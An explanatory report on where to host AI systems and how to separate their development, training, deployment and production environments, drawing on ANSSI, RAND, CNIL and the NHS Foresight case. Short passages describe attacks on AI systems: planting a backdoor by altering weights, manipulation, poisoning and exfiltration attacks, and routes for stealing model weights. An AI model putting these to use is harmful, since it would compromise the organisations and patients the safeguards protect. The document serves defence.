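# Where AI systems are hosted, and how their development, training and production environments are kept apart

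## What has to be protected, and in which phase

An AI system is developed, trained, tested and run on different sets of machines. Engineers write code and try out data on one set. Another, usually far more powerful, computes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Other machines are used for testing, and others run the system for real users. Each set, together with its networks, storage and accounts, is an environment. An organisation that wants to train a model on sensitive records, or to fine-tune one (train an existing model further on its own data), must decide for each step whose machines to use, who may log in to them and what may pass from one environment to the next.

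The English health service made these decisions for Foresight, a model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history much as a chatbot predicts the next word. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, researchers at two London universities trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people. The records held more than 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and procedures, from November 2018 to December 2023. NHS England kept both the records and the trained model inside its Secure Data Environment, a platform where approved researchers analyse data that they cannot take away. Amazon Web Services and the data company Databricks supplied the computing power, but by NHS England's account they could not see the data, the model or the outputs. According to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025),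 NHS staff also had to check that each result could not identify a patient before it left the platform.

NHS England still paused the project in June 2025, after a joint committee of two doctors' bodies objected that it had not known that family doctors' data, collected for Covid-19 research, was being used to train an AI model. The committee's complaint was about permission, and it did not allege a break-in. Secure hosting and separation are meant to keep unauthorised people away from the records and anything produced from them, but they cannot settle who may use the records.

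### The assets

A smaller case is a hospital that fine-tunes a language model on its old discharge letters so that the model can draft new ones. The letters are the training data. Training produces the weights, a file that anyone with access to it can copy. The code includes the scripts that run the training and the configuration of each service. Once doctors use the system, their queries and the model's answers also contain patient details. At run time, software may search a store of documents, such as treatment guidelines or a patient's file, and add the relevant passages to the query before passing it to the model. Access to all of this is controlled by credentials, the passwords and access tokens that people and programs use to prove they are entitled to get in.

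Logs, prompts, user feedback and assessments of a model's failure modes and potentially unsafe capabilities are easier to forget than other assets, but they also need protection. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the British cybersecurity agency (NCSC) published in November 2023 with its American counterpart and partners in other countries, includes them in its list of things to track and protect. An attacker could use the assessments to decide where to start an attack. Logs are often copies of live queries, so they need the same care.

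### The phases

*Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), a compact guide from France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, covers how to host these systems and separate their environments. It divides a system's life into three phases. In the training phase, engineers compute the weights from data they have chosen. In the deployment phase, they connect the model to filters, databases and other applications, and test the result. In the production phase, users query the system.

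ANSSI's middle term, "deployment", can mislead English readers because engineers usually use "deploy" to mean putting a system into service. The NCSC guidelines, which have four stages (design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance), also include the release itself under deployment. In ANSSI's sense, however, a system in deployment has no real users yet. ANSSI also places security audits and tests of answer quality in this phase, although an organisation may run such tests in a separate evaluation environment, particularly when the model under test has tools and simulated targets to use them on.

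Development also has an environment, where people write code and try out data and models, although it is not one of the three phases. ANSSI wants this environment managed to the same level of security as production. What people write there ends up in production, so an intruder who can change it during development doesn't need to attack the production environment.

In the hospital's case the assets would spread over the four environments roughly like this:

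| Asset | Development | Training | Deployment | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Small or invented samples | The full set of letters | Separate test letters | None, except what the weights retain |
| Weights | A base model from outside | Old weights in, new weights out | The finished file, under test | The file that answers users |
| Code | Drafts | Training scripts | The assembled system | The running service |
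| Queries and answers | Invented examples | Only those reused for retraining | Test queries | Live queries, answers and logs |
| Documents for look-up | Samples | Usually none | A test store | The live store |
| Credentials | Access to the code | Access to the letters and processors | Access to the release tools | Access to live services |

The people who need access also differ by phase. A doctor who queries the system has no reason to enter the training environment, while a data scientist may need the full set of letters for a month but not the live patient files.

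Data can also move from production back to training. Some organisations retrain models on real users' queries, so what a doctor typed in production becomes training data for the next version. ANSSI therefore asks project teams to reconsider, at every retraining, who may see what, and advises against retraining a model directly in production. The phases can also be hosted in different places. ANSSI gives the example of training in a public cloud (computing that a provider rents out to many customers over the internet), with deployment and production on the organisation's premises. Our hospital would then need to protect in transit both the letters it sends to the cloud and the weights it brings back.

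### Four security needs

ANSSI names four needs that an attack can damage.

Confidentiality means that only those entitled to see data, weights or queries can see them. It can fail without an attacker. In 2023, Samsung employees disclosed sensitive information about semiconductor technology by typing it into ChatGPT, according to *L’IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026), a threat summary from CERT-FR, ANSSI's incident-response centre. The summary also reports that between 2022 and 2023 criminals used password-stealing software to take over more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts and resold them.

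Integrity means that nobody has changed data, model files or configuration without authorisation. In one of ANSSI's attack scenarios, an intruder gets into the development environment and alters the model's weights directly to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers, so ordinary use of the model may never reveal it.

Availability means that the system works when people need it. Malicious queries can overload a model until it stops answering. A hospital ward that relies on the model to write discharge letters, and can no longer write them by hand, will then stop discharging patients. ANSSI recommends keeping a procedure for doing the work without the AI system.

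Traceability means that investigators can reconstruct who did what and what the system processed. This is harder with AI because the text that reaches the model is often not the text that the user typed. Filters may have rewritten it, and look-up software may have added several pages. A hospital that logs only the doctor's question cannot establish, after an incident, what the model received. ANSSI asks for a record of both the user's original text and the text sent to the model.

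Protection needs vary by asset. ANSSI's *Cybersécurité des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle*, a short undated paper, lists confidentiality and integrity for training data, and confidentiality for live data and results. The model in production and the applications connected to it need confidentiality, integrity and availability. The paper also distinguishes security, which presupposes an attacker, from safety. A model that invents a dosage without anyone's interference has a safety fault. ANSSI considers such faults only where they give attackers an opening, as when a model that writes firewall rules (the rules for which network traffic to let through) makes them too permissive.

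### Some terms from computing

A handful of mechanisms come up wherever engineers try to meet these needs.

Encryption protects confidentiality by scrambling data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. The owner must then guard the key, because anyone who has it can read the data.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If one weight in a file of billions changes, the hash changes too, so comparing the file's hash with a recorded one reveals tampering. The comparison does not show who changed the file, and it fails if an attacker can replace both the file and the recorded hash. A digital signature makes such a replacement detectable. The signer creates it from the hash and a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the file is unchanged and that the holder of the private key signed it. Neither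 a hash nor a signature keeps the file's contents secret.

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software. One physical machine can run many of them, each with its own operating system, and a program called the hypervisor divides the hardware among them and keeps them apart. Cloud providers use virtual machines to put several tenants (customers or projects) on the same equipment, so a flaw in the hypervisor can expose one tenant's data to another.

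A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Chipmakers originally designed GPUs for images, but they also suit the arithmetic of neural networks, and most large models train and run on them. While a GPU works, its own memory holds weights and pieces of the data, normally in readable form. Protecting them on disk and on the network therefore doesn't protect them during processing.

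### Three families of attack and two requirements

ANSSI's guide, published on 29 April 2024, gives public and private organisations 35 recommendations for systems built on large language models: chatbots, document summaries, answers drawn from a body of documents, and code generation. It leaves out data quality, model performance, ethics, privacy and the protection of personal data, so an organisation could follow every recommendation and still end up in the position of the Foresight project. The French text prevails where the English translation differs. The guide remains current. ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page lists it beside publications from May 2026, and the French industry body Campus Cyber goes through it recommendation by recommendation in its *Guide d’implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d’IA générative* (2026). The Campus Cyber guide does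 not cover agents, systems in which a model carries out actions by itself.

ANSSI sorts AI-specific attacks into three families. In a manipulation attack, the attacker sends malicious queries to a system in production to provoke unexpected answers, dangerous actions or an outage. In an infection attack, the attacker alters the training data or inserts a backdoor during training. In an exfiltration attack, the attacker extracts training data, other users' data or the weights from a system in production. The scheme comes from *Sécurité des systèmes d’IA* (2022) by LINC, the innovation laboratory of the French data protection authority, CNIL. Newer documents use other names. ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), which agencies from 18 other countries co-signed, uses the terms evasion, poisoning and extraction, which correspond closely to manipulation, infection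 and exfiltration.

The families are useful, but they draw attention to unusual attacks. An intruder who steals an administrator's password and copies the weights from a disk needs no knowledge of machine learning. The 2025 analysis lists this kind of attack first among its main risk scenarios, and calls the compromise of hosting infrastructure a "plausible and critical attack vector" throughout a system's life. Two of ANSSI's 2024 recommendations address such attacks most directly.

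Recommendation 11 (R11) applies to all three phases. Hosting must meet the project's security needs, above all for confidentiality and integrity, and the organisation must protect training data at rest, in transit and during processing. Recommendation 12 (R12) calls for a dedicated environment for each phase, with separate networks, machines, storage and accounts. This separation is meant to limit lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one compromised machine or environment to others.

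### A model as sensitive as its data

R11 rests on a premise that ANSSI prints as a warning, that a model is as sensitive as the data that went into it. If the hospital's letters are confidential medical records, the file of weights should be treated as a confidential medical record too, wherever anyone copies it.

ANSSI gives two reasons. The first is that models sometimes reproduce passages close to their training data, which ANSSI calls regurgitation. The second is that a neural network can't keep the access rights of individual documents. In a document store, a letter can be open to the cardiologist and closed to the receptionist, but training blends all the letters into one set of numbers, so there is no separate letter to restrict. ANSSI therefore tells organisations to assume that anyone who can use a trained model could reach its training data, and to train only on data that the users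 are entitled to see. Documents that the system looks up at run time can keep their individual permissions, so the hospital might leave its psychiatric letters out of the training set and put them in the look-up store. Alternatively, it might train a separate small model on them for the staff concerned, as Campus Cyber suggests for sensitive data in general.

CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) treats some models as anonymous, which means the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not apply to them. The provider must show case by case that the chance of identifying someone from the model by reasonably likely means is insignificant. In most cases, the evidence must include the results of attacks on the model. Keeping the model behind a login is not enough, because the assessment must also consider access by unauthorised third parties.

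For a decision about hosting, ANSSI's blunter rule still looks like the better starting point. The hospital must choose its machines before training, when there is no model to test. CNIL itself cautions that a model that resists one kind of attack may not resist another. CNIL's test also covers only personal data, and a model that reveals none may still reveal a manufacturing process.

The premise also explains why ANSSI wants R11 applied most strictly to training. The training environment holds the complete data, which the computation normally needs in readable form. It also produces the weights, so damage done there carries over to production. ANSSI treats training as part of the production system's supply chain, because compromised training data compromises the model, and therefore the system, however well the organisation guards the production machines.

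An intruder could take or spoil the most during training, though attacks on that phase are not known to be common. In February 2026 CERT-FR wrote that ANSSI knew of no incident of tampering with a generative model's training data. Production systems are exposed to far more outsiders. CNIL's *Ensuring the security of an AI system's development* (2026) places the most likely risks today in ordinary components such as backups, interfaces and communications, and notes that an attacker may find it easier to reach training data through a software flaw than to infer it from the model. For the hospital, an unprotected backup of the letters would therefore be a more pressing worry than a query designed to extract their contents from the model.

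## Choosing where to host

Whoever runs a machine can usually get at what is on it, so an organisation that picks a host also picks whom to trust. Suppose that the hospital fine-tuning a model on its discharge letters belongs to a group, and that the group must decide where to do each part of the work. It could go about it like this:

1. It classifies the data that each phase uses. Real letters name patients and their illnesses, so they go in the highest class. Invented letters for trying out code go in the lowest.
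2. It gives the model the class of the most sensitive data used to train it, and does so again at every retraining.
3. For each phase it lists who could gain access: the host's own staff, other tenants on the same equipment, courts and agencies that can give the host orders, and intruders.
4. It chooses a host for each phase that keeps those people out well enough and has the processors for the job.

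ANSSI wants the risk analysis to start before training, and it treats a later change of host as a privileged operation that needs approval.

The people in step 3 all depend largely on the host's access to the letters. A court can order a host to hand over only what the host can reach. If the group encrypts its letters and keeps the keys to itself, the host can hand over only scrambled files. Encryption protects the letters in storage, but during training they normally sit in memory in readable form, where an administrator who controls the machine, or an intruder who takes over the administrator's account, could copy them. Trusted execution environments, hardware-protected areas that the operator should be unable to read, are meant to close this gap. So it matters who the administrators are and how much they can read.

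### The main kinds of host

| Host | Who holds the keys | Who administers the machines | Whose law applies | Capacity and choice of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected machines on site | The organisation | Its own staff, in person | Its own country's | Only what it has bought; downloadable models; staff carry updates in by hand |
| Own data centre | The organisation | Its own staff and contractors, often remotely | Its own country's, and that of any foreign contractor with access | Slow to expand; mostly downloadable models |
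| Dedicated cloud (a provider's machines reserved for one customer) | Either side, depending on the contract | The provider runs the hardware, the customer often runs the software | That of the location, the provider and its parent company | Easier to expand, but the customer pays for idle machines |
| Public cloud | The provider by default, the customer if it asks | The provider, up to an agreed point | As for dedicated cloud | The most processors and many of the strongest models |
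| Nationally qualified cloud | Either side, depending on the contract | The provider, under audited rules | For the French qualification, meant to be EU law only | Fewer providers, services and models |
| Consumer AI service | The provider | The provider | The provider's | Strong models at little or no cost, with almost no control |

The rows overlap a little, since a nationally qualified cloud can be either dedicated or public.

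A disconnected machine has no network link to the outside, so an intruder has to enter the building or get something carried in, and people have done both. The American research institute RAND (2024) listed access to disconnected networks and the planting of portable devices among 38 ways to steal a model's weights. For the hospital group, the bigger drawback is that a model that drafts discharge letters needs the patient's current file, which somebody would have to carry to a disconnected machine by hand.

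Self-hosting also limits the choice of model. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep the weights private and sell access, so an organisation that wants to run a model on its own machines usually starts from one that anyone can download.

Capacity matters most in training, which needs far more hardware than everyday use does, but for a shorter time. Say the group picks a downloadable model with 70 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes of GPU memory when it runs, so the group needs at least two GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Retraining all the weights by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the computation also stores a correction for every weight and running averages of earlier corrections. That makes 1,120 gigabytes, or fourteen such GPUs, before counting the working memory needed to process the letters. If the group retrains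 for one week every three months, it will use those GPUs for only four weeks a year, so renting them looks sensible. Lighter methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones. With a smaller model, these methods may fit on a single server.

Consumer AI services are the easiest to rule out for this purpose. ANSSI likens sending text to such a service to storing it on the publisher's disks, and tells organisations never to include personal data, passwords or confidential business records in their queries. It observed in 2024 that most of these services collected what customers sent and used it to improve their models. Business contracts often exclude that reuse, but the customer still has to trust what the provider says about how it handles the text. The ban also covers making synthetic training data, so the group's developers can't paste ten real letters into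 a chatbot and ask for a thousand invented ones.

### Dividing the work with a provider

A customer that rents machines hands over part of the security work to the provider, and how much depends on the service. If it rents virtual machines, the provider secures the building, the hardware and the hypervisor, and the customer secures the operating system, the software, the accounts and the data. On a managed training platform, the provider also runs the operating system and the training software. A customer that only sends queries to a provider's model is responsible for its users' accounts and what they type. In every case the customer decides who gets a login, and the provider cannot correct the mistake if the customer gives one to the wrong person.

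*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) gives RAND's current advice for organisations of all kinds. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* lists the guide's basic measures separately for cloud and on-premises computing. The on-premises list includes guards, badges and biometric checks, cameras, access logs kept for 90 days, backups that nobody can alter, and the destruction of discarded hardware. The cloud list omits the physical measures, which the provider handles, and concentrates on who may log in, how they prove their identity, and how the network is divided and monitored. A hospital group that moves the training of its AI systems to a cloud no longer has to arrange guards for the hardware, but it has as much work to do on logins as before.

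When an organisation subcontracts training, the contract has to cover the provider's security measures. ANSSI expects the organisation to make sure that the provider encrypts the data to a current standard, keeps customers' resources apart, protects the keys and erases the data securely before giving the equipment to somebody else. Secure erasure is easy to overlook in a project that rents a few GPUs for a week.

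### Where the data are and who can demand them

Many cloud contracts promise to keep data in a particular country. The location determines whose police could seize the disks, but other countries may still be able to order the provider to hand over the data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must produce data in its possession, custody or control, wherever it stores them, if the authorities have a valid warrant or order. An American court can therefore reach data that an American company keeps in Paris. The GDPR, however, recognises a foreign order to hand over personal data only if the order rests on an international agreement, so a provider can face conflicting duties.

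French health rules mainly govern where data is hosted. A company that hosts patient data for a hospital needs HDS (*hébergeur de données de santé*, "health data host") certification. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the version introduced by an order of April 2024 requires hosting within the European Economic Area and a written account of the safeguards against access from outside it. It does not require the host to be immune from foreign law. AP-HP's *Décret n° 2026-209 du 24 mars 2026* (2026), a notice from the Paris public hospitals, describes a newer decree that specifies the duty to store the data in the area. The decree also specifies that hosts must tell current and prospective clients what they do about the risk of transfers to non-EU states or unauthorised access by them, which informs clients of the risk but does not remove it.

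In June 2025, a French Senate committee of inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux, who was under oath, said he could not guarantee this, but added that such a transfer had never happened. *A credible and competitive European alternative exists*, on the news aggregator Ground News, summarises his answer as an admission that Microsoft could not block American injunctions. That is fair for an order that a court has upheld, though Microsoft also says it contests requests it considers unfounded.

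American providers also point out that customers can hold their own encryption keys. Amazon has said that since 2020, when it began counting, it has not given the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. It has also set up a separate European cloud with its own legal entities and EU-based staff, though the parent company is still American. The CLOUD Act also covers European companies that do business in the United States, as providers point out. Other countries also demand data stored abroad. In 2024 a Canadian court ordered the French company OVHcloud to produce customer data from servers in France, Britain and Australia.

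For the hospital group, a foreign court order is probably much less likely than a stolen password. But the group can detect and repair a weak password, while it may never hear of an order served on its provider and cannot undo one by changing its own settings. If the group wants protection from that risk, it has to choose a host that provides it.

### SecNumCloud

In France, ANSSI grants cloud services a qualification called SecNumCloud. *SecNumCloud 3.2*, by Cloud Temple, a French hosting company with an interest in the subject, dates the first version to 2016 and the addition of legal sovereignty to version 3.2, in 2022. Before then, the standard was mainly a demanding list of security measures. Version 3.2 added article 19.6, which requires the provider to have its seat in the EU. Shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% of the company each and 39% together. If the provider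 uses a supplier from outside the EU, that supplier must have no technical means of reaching customers' data. The contract must also let customers take back all their data when they leave, according to a document of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament.

The rules cover who owns and operates the service but don't require European software. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, runs Google's cloud software on its own premises and obtained the qualification in December 2025. A customer of such a service should be out of reach of an American warrant, but the customer still depends on an American company for updates.

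ANSSI's recommendation 14 (R14) applies to AI systems in a public cloud. It advises using a SecNumCloud service where any of the following holds:

- the system processes sensitive data;
- the system's effect on the organisation's work is critical;
- its users are not trusted.

The hospital group's letters meet the first condition. Its system might later meet the second if the wards become unable to work without it. The third hardly applies, because only staff can log in. ANSSI gives no reason for including the third condition, but hostile users can attack a system from the inside and test the barriers between customers.

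R14 is advice that a private clinic may ignore, but public bodies have less freedom. In May 2023 the French government revised its "Cloud au centre" policy, which makes cloud computing the normal choice for the state's new systems. Under its ninth rule, a commercial cloud that holds especially sensitive data must have the SecNumCloud qualification or a European equivalent, and must be immune from access by foreign authorities. Data are especially sensitive if their exposure could harm public order, public safety, people's health and lives, or intellectual property. ANSSI reminds public administrations in its guide that the rule applies to AI, so a ministry that trains a model on such data must apply it to the weights too.

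Parliament put the principle into law in May 2024, in article 31 of the digital regulation act known as SREN. The implementing decree followed only on 14 April 2026, according to *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*, by LSTI, one of the companies that audit candidates for the standard. In August, Boero (2026) reported in *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire* that an order from the prime minister had made version 3.2 of SecNumCloud compulsory for hosting the state's most sensitive data with private cloud companies.

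Compliance has been patchy. In a question to the government published by the Assemblée nationale, one deputy complained that the state was struggling to make its own administration use qualified providers. Hospitals' data warehouses, which collect patient records for research, have received 75 million euros of public money. Boero (2026), in *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux*, reported in November that France's public audit office saw progress with the warehouses but regretted that hosting did not always have to meet the highest level of sovereignty. According to the Sénat, senators have proposed a bill to better protect data that public buyers put in the cloud, following the inquiry at which Microsoft testified. A committee report from the Assemblée nationale describes amendments that would apply rules of this kind to a wider range of local authorities.

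The supply of qualified services has also grown. LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud* (2026) reported in September that OVHcloud had obtained the qualification for a public cloud platform, and Numspot for its rented infrastructure. *Grande nouvelle pour Free Pro, qui décroche enfin le graal* (Boero, 2026) reported that Free Pro, a subsidiary of the telecoms group Iliad, obtained it for a private cloud on 1 December, after more than two years of work. Each qualification covers a particular service, and the same company may sell both qualified and unqualified machines, so a buyer who needs GPUs has to check that the certificate covers the GPU service.

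### The French health data platform's long move

The Plateforme des données de santé, or Health Data Hub, gives researchers access to French health records, and its history shows how hard it can be to act on these rules. The government chose Microsoft's Azure cloud for it in 2019 without a competitive tender, according to a Reuters report by Marchandon. CNIL then refused to approve a permanent transfer of the full dataset, citing the reach of American law. In 2020 the government promised to leave Microsoft. *Are We Ready?* (Guardans, 2026), a teaching case about the decision, reports that as of early February 2026 the government had not kept its promise, the decree for the 2024 law was more than a year overdue, and an expert mission had just concluded that a direct move was technically feasible.

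On 23 April 2026, nine days after the decree, the Plateforme des données de santé (2026) chose Scaleway, another Iliad subsidiary. The selection took two and a half months and involved more than 350 technical requirements. No bidder could meet all of the platform's needs, and some of its security options still had to be built. Scaleway held HDS certification at the time, but not yet SecNumCloud. Mobile Europe's *Scaleway to replace Microsoft in hosting French Health Data Hub* mentions a credible "roadmap" towards it.

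The Plateforme des données de santé (2026) had planned to leave Azure gradually during 2026. At its general assembly in May, it expected to take the first step, hosting a copy of the main national health database with Scaleway, at the end of 2026 or the beginning of 2027. The move is under way more than six years after it was promised.

Some of this story supports critics of sovereignty rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Amazon and Google among others, has opposed ownership conditions in European cloud certification, arguing that they shut out leading suppliers. A customer confined to smaller providers may get fewer security specialists, fewer backup sites and fewer ready-made protections. The platform says that its design relies on advanced features of cloud services, and that French and European suppliers have caught up quickly only in recent years.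 But it picked Scaleway partly for security, and it now says the protections it requires are available or within reach. The case against these rules looks stronger on choice and delay than on security, particularly as SecNumCloud also audits a provider's technical defences. Still, a customer that moves before the missing protections exist could become more vulnerable to ordinary intruders.

### Other countries and other sectors

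American government authorisations barely address the reach of American courts, because the customer is the American government. FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal agencies, has traditionally had three levels, Low, Moderate and High, based on the damage a breach would do. The High level has about 400 security controls. The Defense Department has its own impact levels: level 2 for information cleared for the public, levels 4 and 5 for sensitive unclassified information, and level 6 for information classified up to Secret. Neither scheme would protect a French hospital from an American warrant. A FedRAMP High service may still be technically excellent, so a buyer should distinguish certificates of technical security from certificates of protection against foreign legal demands.

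The EU has been trying to agree on its own certificate since 2020. France wanted the top level to include immunity from foreign law, other countries objected, and a 2024 draft left the requirement out. At the end of 2025 the EU had still not adopted the scheme. The European Commission has also announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, intended to expand Europe's computing capacity and set common conditions for public purchases of cloud services. Marchandon reports that in April 2026 the Commission awarded a cloud contract worth 180 million euros to four European companies, Scaleway, OVHcloud, Post Telecom and STACKIT.

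The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers in the EU to keep a register of their technology suppliers, put data locations and audit rights into the contracts, and have a plan for leaving any supplier that an important function depends on. They may still use an American provider. The law mostly addresses the risk that a supplier fails or that a customer cannot leave it. For example, a bank that builds a fraud detector on one company's closed model would have to say what it will do if that company withdraws the model.

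Rules for defence are stricter. ANSSI bars classified information, and information in the lower French category *Diffusion Restreinte* ("restricted distribution"), from third-party AI services. For the most sensitive work, the only options are facilities that the state has approved.

### RAND's security levels

Knowing which laws apply to a host and who owns it is little help in judging how hard it is to break into. In 2024, RAND proposed five security levels for protecting model weights, based partly on interviews with 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security. Each level is meant to resist a stronger attacker than the one below it and includes the measures of all lower levels.

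| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires from hosting |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs; the physical protection of an ordinary cloud data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on staff computers; keys in a management system; a record of every copy |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Central storage on dedicated devices; access only through software that makes copying difficult |
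| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; protection of weights during processing; FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Complete network isolation except for weights in production; protection equal to that for Top Secret material |

An ordinary public cloud is compatible with the lower security levels, and RAND observes that small organisations gain many protections just by using one. From SL4 upwards, the requirements cover the building and the hardware, so a customer can't meet them by changing its settings. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Their opinions on the top levels ranged from thinking that SL3's measures would stop anybody to thinking that nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about whether a laboratory must limit access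 to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a way to reach it for running trained models, but does not cover training. The design is a purpose-built facility, divided into strictly separated parts and connected through data diodes, which let data pass in one direction only. It can be built now with proven technology, but users would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and little physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

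AI laboratories face both parts of the hosting decision at once when they consider new data centres abroad. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes the facilities that train the most advanced models as a separate class, because they concentrate so much value in one place and attract both state hackers and insiders. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) suggests deciding asset by asset which work may go to which jurisdiction and on what conditions, as the hospital group does on a smaller scale.

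The hospital group's most likely serious attackers are criminal gangs and its own staff, so by RAND's definitions it should aim for SL3. It won't fully meet SL3, which includes an elite outside team paid to attempt break-ins and a programme for detecting disloyal employees. RAND advises organisations to implement one level properly before spending on the next. A reasonable plan would be to meet all of SL2 and adopt SL3's rules on storing and accessing the weights early.

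Limiting the rate at which data can leave, a measure from the higher levels, would help the group less than it helps a laboratory, because the group's model is much smaller. A two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second, and about six months if the hardware limits the rate to one megabit per second. The group's 140-gigabyte file would take 19 minutes at the faster rate and 13 days at the slower one. Thirteen days still gives somebody a chance to notice, but not if the hospital checks its logs only once a fortnight. The levels also address only the theft of weights, so they don't show how to protect the letters or keep the service available.

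### A host for each phase

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* describes two points at which an organization chooses between cloud and on-premises machines, first when it obtains the computing power to build a model and again when it puts the finished weights into service. The hospital group can choose differently each time.

**Development.** The group's own data centre is a sound choice, because the code written here will later run next to patient files and the group already has people who manage access to its machines. Developers work with invented letters, so patients' privacy alone would not rule out an ordinary public cloud. The group must keep real letters out, even for a quick test, because they would put the environment in the highest class.

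To train the model, the group rents GPUs for a few weeks from a cloud service with both SecNumCloud and HDS certification. It needs HDS because an outside company will hold patient data, and R14 recommends SecNumCloud because the data are sensitive. Before sending the letters, the group removes names and other details the model does not need, then encrypts the letters with keys it controls. After training, it transfers the weights back to its own systems, has the provider erase the letters and weights, and asks for written confirmation.

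This arrangement, training in a cloud and running locally, has a weakness that is easy to miss. The complete set of letters goes to an outside host, in the phase for which ANSSI wants its hosting rule applied most strictly, while the less revealing daily work stays at home. The reason for accepting it is capacity. If a smaller model trained by one of the lighter methods writes good enough letters, the group should buy one more server and train on its own premises. It should try that first, with a few hundred letters, before signing a cloud contract. (Several hospitals could also train a shared model without pooling their letters, a method called federated learning.)

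The group tests the model in its own data centre, on machines separate from those that serve the wards. Sending the model to an outside testing company would mean choosing another host and repeating the same checks.

The group runs the production model in its own data centre because the load is steady, two or so GPUs are affordable, and the live patient files are already there. Doctors can also keep using the system if the internet connection fails. A hospital that runs the model for legally separate hospitals may itself need HDS certification, because it hosts their patients' data.

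All this assumes that the group's data centre is well run. Many hospitals are short of security staff, and a group that owns its machines still needs people to install updates and watch for intruders at night. A group that does not meet SL2 on its own premises would do better to host production with the qualified provider too, and to spend the savings on managing its accounts and on a second network link.

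## Encrypting and verifying data in storage and in transit

One program exports the hospital group's discharge letters from the records system, another removes names and other details, and the group stores the result until somebody sends it to the cloud provider. The provider stores it too, then sends it over its internal network to the rented GPUs for training. Somebody could read or change the letters at any of these stages. Encryption protects against reading, and hashes and signatures reveal changes, but none of these helps if the letters were already bad when the group collected them.

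Say there are two million letters of about 5 kilobytes each, or 10 gigabytes in all. The group splits them into 10,000 files of 200 letters. Such files, called shards, let many machines read a dataset at once.

### Encryption in storage

The usual method is AES-256, the strongest version of the Advanced Encryption Standard, which uses a 256-bit (32-byte) key. It encrypts data 16 bytes at a time, in 14 rounds of substituting, shuffling and mixing in material derived from the key. Anyone with the key can reverse the rounds. Without it, an attacker more or less has to guess among about 10<sup>77</sup> keys, which would take more than 10<sup>51</sup> years on average at a billion billion guesses a second. A quantum computer would need fewer steps, but still about 10<sup>38</sup>. *AI Data Security*, guidance that the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with the FBI and cybersecurity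 agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends AES-256 for this reason. Modern processors have special instructions for AES and can encrypt the group's 10 gigabytes in seconds.

Where data is encrypted affects what the encryption protects against. Full-disk encryption unlocks the whole disk when the machine starts, so it mainly protects against someone who steals the disk or buys it second-hand. A program can instead encrypt each shard separately before storing it. In GCM, a common mode of AES, the program also attaches a 16-byte tag, and decryption fails if anyone without the key has altered the encrypted shard.

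The group then has to put the key somewhere. If it leaves the key in a file beside the letters, a thief will take both. Envelope encryption avoids this with two layers of keys:

1. For each shard, the export program generates a random data key and encrypts the shard with it.
2. The program sends the data key to a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device holding a master key that never leaves it. The module encrypts the data key with the master key and sends back the result.
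3. The program stores the encrypted data key next to the encrypted shard and wipes the plain data key from its memory.
4. When a training machine needs the shard, it sends the encrypted data key to the module. The module checks that the machine has permission, logs the request and returns the plain data key, and the machine decrypts the shard.

Somebody who copies the whole store now gets encrypted shards and encrypted keys. The module handles only the 10,000 short keys, not the letters themselves, so a fairly slow device can protect a very large dataset. The NSA and its partners want the cryptographic hardware certified to an American standard, FIPS 140-3. They suggest the standard's third security level, which requires a module to respond to physical tampering, for example by erasing its keys. However, they leave the choice of level to each organisation's risk assessment.

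The group should use different master keys for the letters, the weights, the logs and the backups, and different ones again for each environment. If an account in the deployment environment leaks, the module will refuse to decrypt the training letters' keys for it. The group should also divide the work between people, so that the storage administrators cannot use the keys and the key administrators cannot reach the storage. Copying the letters then takes two dishonest employees, or an intruder with two stolen accounts. If the group runs the module itself, the provider's storage staff are in the same position as its own, and the group can refuse all further requests on the day training ends. (None of this protects the letters while the training machines are working on them.)

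Keys also need replacing from time to time. To rotate the master key, the module decrypts the 10,000 data keys with the old master key and encrypts them with a new one, leaving the encrypted letters unchanged. This limits how long a stolen master key stays useful. It doesn't stop an intruder who already has plain data keys, so after a break-in the group must encrypt the letters again with new data keys. Even then, the intruder keeps anything copied earlier. Automatic rotation in cloud key services often does less than customers expect, because it typically uses the new master key only for new data and keeps the old one for everything already stored.

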